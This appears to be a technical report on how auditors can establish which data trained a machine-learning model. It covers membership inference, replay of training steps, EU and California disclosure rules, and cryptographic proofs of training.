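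An investigator who knows the image format can use the pixel range, but a company could shift its data by a secret amount. Realistic reconstructions can also be wrong, as with gradient inversion. *Training Data Reconstruction* (2024) points out that a single confidently classified example, repeated many times, can satisfy the conditions the search relies on if the classifier fits its data exactly. It concludes that nobody can guarantee a realistic-looking reconstruction was in the training set.

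### What memorised text proves

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data, which is more direct evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this can be sound proof of training if the passage is long (say 50 tokens), hard to predict, and not supplied by the prompt. A model that had never seen the passage could produce it only by luck, because there would be an enormous number of other plausible continuations.

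Such a match proves that the model trained on those words, though they may have come from a quotation on a website. It doesn't prove that the dataset contained the rest of the book, and it is almost no evidence of what else the dataset contained. A summary is much weaker evidence than a verbatim passage. Zhang and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books, but ChatGPT could have based those summaries on Wikipedia.

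Failing to extract a text from a model does not show that the text was absent from its training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) took the 1,000 texts that a statistical test ranked as most likely to be in a model's training data, and 713 of them were. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even the easiest of the 713 to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of producing those tokens.

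### How accurate are membership tests?

That ranking came from membership inference, which uses subtler signs than repetition. A model usually has a lower loss on text it has trained on, so a low loss is some evidence of inclusion. But plain, formulaic text has a low loss even if the model never trained on it. The better tests therefore use reference models trained without the text to estimate the expected loss, and check whether the model's loss is lower.

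Statisticians treat the question of whether a model trained on a given text as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model didn't train on the text, and a false positive is a wrong conclusion that it did. The usual accuracy measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. An auditor cares more about how many training texts the test identifies when it wrongly flags only 1 per cent of other texts.

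Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models, with up to about a billion parameters, to measure how well a strong test can do. When the models were trained for one pass on the usual amount of data for their size, the test's AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. Ten passes through the data raised the AUC to 0.797 for a model with 140 million parameters.

The cleanest current figures come from a randomised experiment by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data order and checkpoints for OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Banaei and colleagues repeated its final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining, inserting one document from each of 7,814 pairs. They matched the documents in each pair by source, length and difficulty, and chose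 which one to insert by coin flip. The institute's own model, trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, served as the ideal reference model.

With that reference, the AUC was 0.767 for new documents that appeared once in training, but at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent the test detected only 3.8 per cent of them. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8 per cent. Without any reference model, the best AUC was 0.566. The table compares references and gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model was trained on a whole collection.

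| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from before the final stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same data in the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

The test can therefore be reliable for a few dozen documents even when it is unreliable for one. Repetition also makes single documents easier to detect. The test detected 6 per cent of arXiv papers inserted once and 79 per cent of those inserted eight times, though these rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher repetition levels. Short StackExchange posts were easier to detect than papers, and the test detected 52 per cent of them with a threshold set for that site alone.

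Membership inference works better on models fine-tuned on a small dataset. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 across six datasets. On one of them, its test identified 19.8 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

Even a 1 per cent false-positive rate can be far too high for screening. Banaei and colleagues calculate that if one document in 500 was in the training data, more than 99 of every 100 documents their basic test flagged would not have been in it.

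A negative result is also weak evidence that a document was absent from the training data. A test that catches 3.8 per cent of members misses the rest, and traces fade as training continues. Documents that the model saw in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines how a model's owner could rebut an accusation. As noted earlier, a forged training record could supply a false rebuttal.

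### Can a membership test count as proof?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a test can't prove a commercial model was trained on a particular text, because nobody can bound the test's false-positive rate, the chance that it would flag a model trained without the text. To measure that rate, someone would have to train the model again without the text, perhaps many times, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money.

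Testing the existing model on other texts doesn't establish the false-positive rate for a particular article. Suppose half of all training runs that excluded the article would still produce a model with an unusually low loss on it, while no run would do so for other excluded articles. Testing those other articles would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, even though the rate for this article is 50 per cent. Articles published after the model's training cut-off are often used for such comparisons, but they also differ in topic and style, which can affect the loss.

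Comparing a published work with its unpublished drafts can mislead, because publication changes what the rest of the web says. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list. A company might remove every excerpt of the books from its training data and still train on Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages. Its model would then assign the published text a higher probability than a version with another name, and a test based on that comparison would wrongly indicate that the company had trained on the books.

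The experiment with OLMo 2 partly supports this argument. Training on arXiv papers made the model better at predicting similar papers it had never seen, raising the log-likelihood per token by 0.042 on average. Having seen the paper itself added only 0.023. An auditor without matched non-members could easily mistake the first effect for the second. However, a reference trained on the same data in a different order did almost as well as the ideal one. Zhang and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest against outsiders testing a secret model, and weaker against an auditor who can obtain the training recipe, the data and enough computing power.

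Retraining doesn't deal with near-copies, however. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 200 news articles that other outlets had republished with small changes. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model many times, with and without each article and its near-copies. They set the membership test's threshold in the usual way, using models trained on neither, to give a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. When the training data included near-copies, the test classified 99.7 per cent of absent articles as present.

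Removing the closest copies and retraining didn't help much. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the copies that remained still caused error rates of 92 to 99 per cent. Liu and colleagues could bring the worst-case rate down from 88 to 5 per cent by raising the threshold. But the test then detected none of the articles that had been in the data without near-copies, down from 34 per cent.

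The same scores were very good at detecting whether some version of an article had been present, with an AUC of 0.98. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors report exposure to the family of near-copies and give no verdict on the exact text unless they can rule out the others. Which copy the company took may matter a great deal to a newspaper that licenses an article to one website, but it may not matter to an author who objects to any use of the words.

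A company can also make detection harder on purpose. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) considers a developer who paraphrases the text before training. It finds that current tests respond mostly to surface wording and to differences between collections of text, so they are poor evidence that a model has learned the content.

An author can avoid the missing-null problem by planting something random before publication. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing a meaningless code at random from a long list and hiding it in a web page. Later, the author ranks every code on the list by how likely the model finds it. If the model never trained on the page, and nobody else copied the code, the published code is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. With 1,000 possible codes, it has at most a 1 per cent chance of landing in the top ten. The test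 needs no reference models or knowledge of the rest of the data. But it can't help with pages the company collected before the author added a code, and the company's cleaning software may remove the code and keep the article.

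## What does the identification problem predict for data-governance audits?

Most rules on training data require companies to describe the data or erase it. Proof of which examples went into a model becomes necessary when someone disputes the description or doubts that the company erased what it promised to.

### What do the rules require?

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data, for example after they withdraw consent. The article has exceptions and doesn't mention machine-learning models. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that regulators could order a company to erase unlawfully processed training data and, where proportionate, the model. Regulators can also demand any information they need for their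 work. This could include checkpoints, but the GDPR doesn't specifically require companies to save them.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), most developers must name the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. They don't have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources.

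Suppose a developer scraped 50,000 domains and names the 5,000 it took the most from. A photographer whose website isn't on the list can't tell whether the developer skipped it or took too little from it to list it. If the website is on the list, the developer may have taken other pictures from it but not the disputed one. So a summary also has a very large identified set. This is partly deliberate, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets.

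The duty to publish summaries of training content began in August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, but developers have until August 2027 to publish them for models already on the market. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. They scored each summary on 242 points, including clarity and completeness. The photographer couldn't tell even from a summary with a perfect score whether a developer had used a particular picture.

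The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission says the office will not check whether a developer used specific content.

The Office can obtain more than the public summary. Developers must give it technical documentation on request, including where the data came from and how they selected it. If the documents aren't enough to assess compliance, Article 92 of the Act allows the Office to examine the model. In July 2026, the Commission adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which lists the kinds of access it may demand, including source code, model weights and the same access as the developer's own employees. The list doesn't mention gradients, past checkpoints or training data, but it is open-ended, so the Commission might be able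 to demand them if the developer has kept them.

California's AB 2013 has required developers of public generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets since January 2026. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain personal information (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law doesn't expressly require a list of works. According to the California law firm ECJ, legislators considered requiring a description of each dataset but chose the less demanding wording.

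OpenAI's disclosure lists only broad sources, such as public material, partnerships and users. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has challenged the law as compelled speech and argues that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. A federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 but had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete whole models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the face-recognition models it developed with its users' pictures and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Deleting a whole model makes it unnecessary to measure how much each picture affected it, but someone must still establish which models the company trained on the pictures.

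| Rule | What it requires | Evidence regulators receive |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 17 | Erasure | Information they request, possibly including checkpoints |
| AI Act, public summary | Description | The summary, plus documents and possibly model access on request |
| California, AB 2013 | Description | The posted summary |
| Everalbum order | Erasure of data and models | A sworn statement |

None of these rules routinely gives regulators gradients or a sequence of checkpoints, and none directly requires proof that a particular example was or wasn't in a batch. But a copyright claim may depend on proving that a work was included in training, and a company that says it has retrained a model without someone's data is claiming that the data was left out.

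### What can a replay prove?

Suppose a regulator does obtain the checkpoints from before and after a training step, along with the batch the company says it used. If replaying the step on that batch reproduces the later checkpoint, this shows only that the step is plausible, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* notes, because every other batch in the identified set would pass too. In the earlier example with two cat pictures, that means 76 different pairs.

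A clear mismatch shows that something in the company's statement is false. Besides the batch, the statement covers the learning rate, the software, the hardware and any changes to the pictures before training. A company might name the right pictures but forget to report how its software cropped them, so the auditor must rule out such mistakes before concluding that the company lied about its data.

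The earlier measurements suggest that a replay would expose crude lies, such as reporting a batch in which every example is false. A single false example can be much harder to detect because it may not produce a clear mismatch.

Suliman and colleagues point out that proving what data a model was trained on requires recomputing every step, which may not be possible for large models. Checking a random sample takes less computation, but works better for catching a lie than for proving that there is none. Suppose a company hides its use of a photograph at 50 steps of a 30,000-step training run, and that recomputing any of those steps would expose the lie. An auditor who checks 300 steps has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. Checking about 1,750 steps raises the chance to 95 per cent. If the company used the photograph at only one step, 1,750 checks would have less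 than a 6 per cent chance of finding it.

### Is it harder to prove that a record wasn't used?

For a single step, proving that the company used a photograph has the same logical form as proving that it didn't. The auditor must rule out every compatible batch without the photograph in the first case, and every compatible batch with it in the second.

Over a whole training run, proving exclusion is much harder, because it requires a conclusive result at every step instead of at just one.

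Suppose the company used the photograph at 50 steps, each of which has a 10 per cent chance of being conclusive. If the chances are independent, the auditor has a 99.5 per cent chance of proving that the company used it. Suppose instead that the company never used the photograph, and each of the 30,000 steps has a 99.9 per cent chance of ruling it out. About 30 steps will probably remain undecided, and the chance that none will is roughly 1 in 11 trillion.

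Evidence from finished models also fits this prediction. If a language model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage word for word, that can prove the passage was in its training data. But neither a failed extraction nor a negative membership test can prove that a passage was absent.

Exclusion can be easier to prove for a single step. When a network's first layer is wide enough, the affine-hull test described earlier can rule out almost any absent photograph without identifying the batch. But to prove exclusion for a whole run, an auditor needs a result like this at every step.

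If two customers gave a company identical records, an auditor can't tell from a model update whose copy the company used. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* compares training a model to building a castle from Lego bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants a brick back, the builder could return the other friend's unused brick and keep the castle intact. Whether the company can likewise keep its model after one customer asks for erasure is a legal question.

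### One disputed record, three verdicts

The one-parameter model from the first section is small enough for an auditor to list every compatible batch. Each batch has two examples, with inputs of 1, 2 or 3 and labels of 0 or 1. Training starts at w = 0. In the first step, an example with label 1 raises w by 0.05 times its input, and an example with label 0 has no effect.

Suppose the disputed record has input 3 and label 1, written (3, 1). If the auditor can measure w exactly, the verdict depends on the final value of w.

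| New value of w | Compatible batches | Batches containing (3, 1) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | The company used the record in this step |
| 0.20 | 2 | 1 | The update doesn't show whether the company used it |
| 0.10 | 4 | 0 | The company didn't use the record in this step |

When w moves to 0.20, the company used either (1, 1) and (3, 1), or (2, 1) twice. Only the first batch contains the disputed record. If the company drew each example independently and at random from the six possibilities, there is a 67 per cent chance that it used the record. The chance is higher than 50 per cent because the company could have drawn (1, 1) and (3, 1) in either order, while there is only one way to draw (2, 1) twice.

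This difference could matter in a civil case, where the claimant often has to show only that something is more likely than not. A 67 per cent chance would meet that standard, but a 50 per cent chance would not. If the company chose the batch deliberately, neither figure is justified, because the identified set shows which batches are possible but doesn't give their probabilities.

Extra facts can settle an undecided case. If the company's software never picks the same entry twice in a batch, and the dataset has only one copy of (2, 1), then the company can't have used (2, 1) twice. The only remaining batch contains the disputed record, (3, 1), so the auditor can conclude that the company used it. The auditor needs evidence about both the software and the dataset to defend that conclusion.

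The verdict at 0.25 depends on having a complete list of possible examples. If the company might also have had an example with input 4 and label 1, it could have reached 0.25 with inputs of 1 and 4, and the case would be undecided. The verdict at 0.10, that the company didn't use the record, is safer because it doesn't depend on a complete list. The disputed record alone would have raised w by 0.15, and no example with a positive input and a label of 0 or 1 could have brought w back down.

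Noise can also change the verdict. With the earlier tolerance of 0.06, a batch containing (2, 1) twice would also pass when w moves to 0.25. That batch doesn't contain the disputed record, so the auditor can no longer conclude that the company used the record.

### Who benefits when the result is undecided?

If the auditor's assumptions are right, the identified set always contains the true batch. So if the company used the photograph, at least one compatible batch contains it, and a correct analysis of the update can never show that the photograph was absent. A dishonest company that names a compatible batch without the photograph can show only that the update doesn't prove the company used it.

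The outcome may then depend on who has the burden of proof. If a photographer must prove that the company used a picture, an inconclusive result favours the company. But the GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its main principles, so an inconclusive result might count against a company in a dispute over personal data.

An auditor loses this protection by treating a replay match as proof that the stated batch was used. The auditor should also check whether a batch containing the disputed record would have passed.

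### When would more computing power help?

With real images, an auditor usually can't list every batch compatible with an update, but two well-chosen ones are enough to show that the update can't settle a dispute. The company can look for a compatible batch without the photograph, and the photographer's expert can look for one with it. If both succeed, no faster computer or better search method could prove from the update alone which side is right.

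If only one side finds a batch, the result is less clear, because the other side may have searched badly. For example, the reconstruction method DAGER failed on slightly noisy gradients, but the newer TIGER recovered most of the text from them.

By contrast, no method can recover the labels in the earlier example with four images and two possible labellings. An auditor should therefore look for equivalent batches before running a larger search. The rank tests and linear equations described earlier can reveal some of them quickly.

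If equivalent batches exist, more computing power could still help the auditor analyse new evidence, such as a second step that used the same batch.

### Which conclusions can an auditor defend?

An auditor relies on outside restrictions, such as a fixed pool of examples, a known batch size, whole-number pixel values or a rule against repeated examples, much as an economist relies on the assumption that rainfall doesn't affect demand. Anyone who doubts a restriction can also doubt the conclusion, so each restriction needs its own evidence.

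An audit report can make this clear by giving the verdict under each set of restrictions. When w moves to 0.20, the auditor could report that the update alone doesn't show whether the company used (3, 1), but that it does if the software never repeats an example and the dataset has no duplicates. A court could then focus on whether those two conditions hold.

Even without further restrictions, the auditor may be able to report something that is true of every compatible batch. When w moves to 0.20, every compatible batch contains (2, 1) or (3, 1). If these examples are pictures by two different photographers, neither photographer can prove from the update that the company used their picture. An organisation that represents both could prove that the company used at least one of its members' pictures.

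The auditor can also report a range for the share of documents that are unlicensed. Suppose a company shows an auditor 90 per cent of its training documents, and 2 per cent of these lack a licence. The unlicensed share of the whole dataset is then between 1.8 per cent, if every hidden document is licensed, and 11.8 per cent, if none is. Economists use the same reasoning when some people don't answer a survey.

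The auditor could get a single figure of 2 per cent by assuming that the hidden documents resemble the others. That assumption might be reasonable if the auditor had chosen the 90 per cent at random, but it would be hard to defend if the company had chosen which documents to hide.

### How far does the comparison with economics go?

Economists sometimes face false tax returns and dishonest survey answers, but people don't usually set market prices to mislead them. Koopmans's prankster offers a false explanation of genuine prices and quantities, but a dishonest company may be able to invent the observations too, since it writes the training record itself.

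Suliman and colleagues describe an attack in which the company claims an extremely small learning rate. Suppose an auditor accepts errors of up to 10⁻⁶. The company invents a series of checkpoints in a straight line from a random starting point to its finished model, each 5 × 10⁻⁷ from the next. It claims a learning rate so low that no batch would move the parameters by more than 5 × 10⁻⁷. When the auditor replays a step, the result will land within 10⁻⁶ of the next checkpoint, whatever batch the company names.

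If the distance between the starting point and the finished model is 10, this false record needs 20 million steps. An auditor should be suspicious of a record that long with steps that tiny. Suliman and colleagues add that the company must also know the auditor's tolerance in advance. Still, the attack shows that an auditor can't treat the checkpoints and learning rate as reliable observations just because each step passes replay.

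Their formal test for data forging gives the forger less freedom than a real company has. The auditor trains the model and picks a random step for the forger to falsify, whereas a real company trains its own model and decides which steps to misreport.

Computational difficulty matters in an audit in a way it doesn't in economics. An economist can't prefer one of two demand curves that fit the same data merely because the other was hard to find. But a company can pass off a false batch only if it can find one that reproduces the update. If valid exact substitutes are infeasible to find, as Suliman and colleagues conjecture, an exact match at replay could be strong evidence for the stated batch.

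However, the conjecture concerns a company that already has a batch and needs a substitute for it. A company that plans ahead can choose both batches before training, which may be much easier. Cryptographers make the same distinction between finding a match for a given message and finding any two messages that match. In the earlier example with two scanned pages and a stamp, a company could create a batch whose labels it could later swap. This wouldn't hide the pages, but it would let the company misstate how it had labelled them.

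None of the rules described above requires an auditor to ask whether another dataset could have produced the same update or model. They rely largely on statements from the company and on penalties for failing to comply. Under the AI Act, a developer that gives the AI Office misleading information can be fined, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Everalbum had to make its statement under penalty of perjury. To use an update to prove that a company's statement about a batch is false, an auditor must show that the stated batch couldn't have produced the update.

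## Which records would let an auditor establish what data were used?

A company can create evidence while it trains, so that an auditor doesn't have to work backwards from an update. It can publish a fingerprint of its dataset before training starts, let a random process it doesn't control pick the examples for each step, and save enough checkpoints for an auditor to replay the steps. Each measure removes a choice that a dishonest company could otherwise make after a dispute begins.

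### Committing to the dataset

A commitment usually starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one pixel of a picture gives a completely different string, and finding two files with the same string is computationally infeasible. A company that publishes the hash of its dataset before training can't later pass off a different dataset as the one it committed to, because the hashes wouldn't match.

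The company can use a Merkle tree to let an auditor check one picture without seeing the rest. The company hashes every picture, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. Publishing the root commits the company to the whole dataset. To show that a picture is in a dataset of a million, the company reveals the picture and 20 hashes, and the auditor recomputes the root from them.

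In the one-parameter model, ruling out the claim that the company used (2, 1) twice required evidence that the dataset had only one copy of that example. A commitment can supply that evidence, but if the committed list had two copies, it would not rule out the claim, because the company can still choose which of the committed examples to name.

### Drawing the batches at random

For a dataset of 1,024 examples and batches of 10, *zkUnlearner* counts about 3.3 × 10²³ batches that exclude a particular example. A company that has secretly trained on that example can search these for a batch with a similar gradient. If a random draw splits the dataset into batches instead, the company has only 103 to choose from in each pass through the data.

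*zkUnlearner* makes the draw with a verifiable random function. The company holds a secret key and registers a matching public key. From the secret key and an agreed input, the function produces a random-looking number and a proof that the company computed it correctly, which anyone can check with the public key. The company divides the number by the size of the dataset, and the remainder gives the position of the next example. (The paper's formula divides by one less than the size, which would leave one example that the draw never picks.)

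A company that already knows the draws when it commits to its dataset could arrange the list so that the draws select the examples it wants. It could also try many keys and keep the one whose draws suit it best. To prevent both, the input could combine the step number with the result of a public lottery held after the company has registered its key and committed to the list.

### What an exact replay adds

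With the data and the draws fixed, a replay checks the arithmetic. If every step matches exactly, the finished model is the one that the committed data produce under the stated program, starting parameters and draws. (Where honest replays differ slightly, the auditor again needs a tolerance.)

This conclusion holds even if the update doesn't identify the batch. Suppose the draw selects two copies of (2, 1), and the company secretly uses (1, 1) and (3, 1) instead. The replay matches because both batches move w to 0.20. But the declared batch would have produced the same model, so (3, 1) has had no effect. If the draw had selected (1, 1) and (2, 1), replacing (2, 1) with (3, 1) would have moved w to 0.20 instead of 0.15, and the replay would have exposed the substitution.

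Without the draw, a hidden example can affect the model. The company can calculate the update that (3, 1) would produce and then look for listed examples that reproduce it. An auditor could replay every step perfectly and might find that every declared example is licensed, even though the company chose those examples to imitate one it had no right to use.

A commitment, a random draw and a replay together give good evidence that the company followed its stated procedure, but they still leave several ways to cheat:

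- A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the company committed to it, but it doesn't show where the file came from. The company could commit to a stolen photograph and describe it as licensed, or to articles written by another model that had trained on a novel.
- The company could start from parameters that already reflect forbidden data.
- It could keep an honest record of one training run and sell a model from another.

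### Proof of learning since 2021

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed the kind of training record described in the first section and has a verifier replay only some of the segments between checkpoints. The scheme is secure only if no one can produce a passing record with less computation than the original training took. Researchers have since found ways to make false records that pass, mainly by exploiting the verifier's tolerance for error.

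*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) evaluates a cheating strategy by its profit, which is the reward minus the cost of computation. In its experiments, checking 50 of 1,000 passes through the data took 6.1 per cent of the training time. Making cheating unprofitable may be enough when a customer pays a contractor to train a model, but it is less reassuring in a copyright dispute, where a company may gain far more from hiding data than it would spend on computation.

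*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses the tolerance by controlling how the trainer's and auditor's machines round numbers. An auditor who doubts a result repeats the training, and both sides keep hashes of their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the half that contains the first difference, and so on. In a run of 30,000 steps, they can find the step where the two runs first differ in about 15 comparisons. Training and auditing a logistic regression this way took 7 seconds, while an earlier cryptographic proof of the same task took 72. However, the auditor needs enough computing power to repeat the whole run, which few outsiders have for a large model.

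Replay now appears mostly as part of larger systems. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) say that it takes little computation but offers statistical guarantees, not cryptographic ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists proof of learning as a possible way to verify AI treaties. In one proposal it covers, inspectors would study logs from a sample of chips, and the two sides would run the checks on a neutral computing cluster that both trust.

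### Proving a step without showing the data

A company may be willing to prove that it trained a model correctly but unwilling to show an auditor its data or parameters. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as one that shows a model was trained correctly on a committed dataset and reveals nothing else about the model or the dataset.

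To make such a proof, the company first writes the training step as a large set of equations. Many of these equations contain sums, because each entry in a matrix product is a sum. The sumcheck protocol lets an auditor check a sum without adding up the terms.

Suppose the company wants to prove that four committed numbers, 1, 1, 4 and 6, add up to 12. It writes them as the values of the formula f(x, y) = 1 + 3x + 2xy, where x and y are each 0 or 1.

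1. The company adds the formulas for y = 0 and y = 1, which leaves 2 + 8x, and sends this to the auditor. At x = 0 and x = 1 it gives 2 and 10, which total 12 as claimed.
2. The auditor picks a random value for x, say 5. The formula 2 + 8x then gives 42.
3. The company sends f(5, y), which is 16 + 10y. At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 16 and 26, which total 42.
4. The auditor picks a random value for y, say 7, for which 16 + 10y gives 86. The company uses its commitment to prove that f(5, 7) really is 86.

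If the four numbers didn't add up to 12, the company would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly disagree with the true one at a random x. To hide the disagreement, the company would have to send another false formula in the next round, and the last check would almost certainly expose it. Real proofs use random values of x and y from an enormous range, so the chance of a false claim passing is negligible.

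Checking four numbers takes two rounds, and checking a billion takes about 30. Real proofs also mask the formulas so that they reveal nothing about the data. For functions that aren't simple sums and products, such as softmax, the company proves that each input-output pair appears in a published table.

### How much do these proofs cost?

Making a proof is slow because the proof must cover every intermediate value in the calculation, although checking it is quick. Xia and colleagues report that the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total for one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters. The work fits on a single graphics card only because the software handles one layer at a time.

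*zkDL* (2023) could prove an update to a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system designed to combine proofs from many steps, takes about 15 minutes per step for an image network.

So far, proofs for larger models have covered only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove an entire LoRA training step, from the model's predictions to the parameter update. Xia and colleagues report that proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 29 days on one graphics card.

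The calculation that these systems prove also differs from the one that developers normally run. The proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so the software first converts the model's floating-point numbers to a fixed-point format. A company that trained in the usual way therefore can't use such a proof to show exactly how it reached its recorded checkpoint, because it would have had to train in the proof's arithmetic from the start.

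Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving how well a committed model performs on text that an auditor chooses, without proving any training steps. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations they measured took 131 seconds to prove. The proof can show that a model has an unusually low loss on a disputed article, but this is only a membership test with a trustworthy score, so as evidence of training it has the same weaknesses as other membership tests.

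The company must commit to the model before it sees the auditor's text. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider that knew the audit data in advance could obtain a valid certificate of over 99 per cent accuracy for a model that scored below 30 per cent on fresh data from the same source.

### Flagging examples with nearly the same gradient

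*zkUnlearner* combines proofs of training with the random draws described above, for use when a company must retrain its model without certain examples. The company keeps its original commitment and adds a committed list of bits, one per example, with 0 for removed and 1 for kept. The proof multiplies each example's error by its bit, so a removed example contributes nothing to the gradient. After a later removal request, an example stays in only if both its old and new bits are 1, so the company can't bring back a removed example undetected.

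Random draws don't help if the dataset contains a gradient replica of the removed example, because the replica will be drawn during normal retraining and have nearly the same effect. *zkUnlearner* therefore requires the company to prove, before each update, whether each example in the batch has a gradient within a set distance of the removed example's gradient. The auditor learns which examples are suspiciously close without seeing them.

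The comparison covers one example at a time, so it can miss combinations of examples that can substitute for others. At w = 0 in the one-parameter model, (3, 1) has a gradient of −3 and (2, 1) has a gradient of −2. With a threshold of 0.5, a check for substitutes for (3, 1) would not flag (2, 1). Yet two copies of (2, 1) have the same average gradient as (1, 1) and (3, 1). The random draw stops a company from choosing such a combination deliberately.

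It is also unclear what should happen to a flagged example. It could be removed too, but it may belong to someone else who wants it in the model. *zkUnlearner* notes that a malicious data owner could exploit a rule of removing flagged examples to get other people's data removed, and leaves the problem open. For an auditor, the flag is most useful as a warning that removing one record may change the model very little.

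The tests were very small. Proving one step took 0.94 seconds for a batch of 50 examples and a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. The separate check for similar gradients took 0.62 seconds on a linear model.

Exact hashes also fail to match copies of the same photograph saved at different qualities. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that could help. The company commits to its dataset and model parameters, proves that training on the dataset produced those parameters, and later answers auditors' questions with further proofs. A photographer's expert could ask whether the committed dataset contains any picture that closely resembles the disputed one.

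### Adding licences and quotas to the proof

A training step can be computed correctly and still break a rule about which data the company may use. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) include such rules in the proof. They hash each example together with its source, its licence and a fingerprint of the software that prepared it, and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. The company commits to this tree and to a manifest that lists the permitted sources, the sampling method, the training settings and any quotas.

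Suppose the manifest allows at most 5,000 examples from one news site in each pass. The company can prove that its batches stayed within this limit without revealing which articles they contained. It can either draw batches from a public seed, so the auditor can repeat the draw, or keep the positions secret and prove that every example came from the committed list.

Akgül and colleagues then combine the proofs for all the steps into a single proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes under 200 milliseconds to check. Making the proofs takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step and requires approximations that make the model slightly worse at predicting text. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so these times can't be compared directly with those for *zkLoRA*.

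The proof binds the company to its licence labels but doesn't show whether they are true. If the company marks a pirated novel as public domain, every training step will still match the manifest. The false label becomes easier to punish, though, because the company committed to it before training and can't later blame a clerical error in the audit.

### How Training Witnesses works

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) replaces most of the cryptographic proof with random replays. A program running alongside the training software writes a record of every step. Each record contains a hash of the batch and fingerprints of the parameters and the optimiser's running totals before and after the step. It also contains a hash of the previous record, so altering an old record would break the chain of hashes.

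After writing these entries, the program uses a hash of them to decide whether to replay the step. In the main tests it replayed 1 per cent of steps. The company has to record each result before learning whether the program will check it, so the company can't cheat only on the unchecked steps.

Saving every parameter at every step would be too slow, so the fingerprint is computed by multiplying each table of weights by a narrow table of fixed random numbers and hashing the smaller result. For a row of three weights a, b and c, the fingerprint might be (a + 2b + 2c)/3. Changing only one weight always changes this number, so a cheat must change at least two to keep it the same, for example by adding 2 to a and subtracting 1 from b. With a longer fingerprint, the cheat must change more weights. Each replay also compares one weight chosen at random, which is more likely to be a changed one if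 the cheat has changed many.

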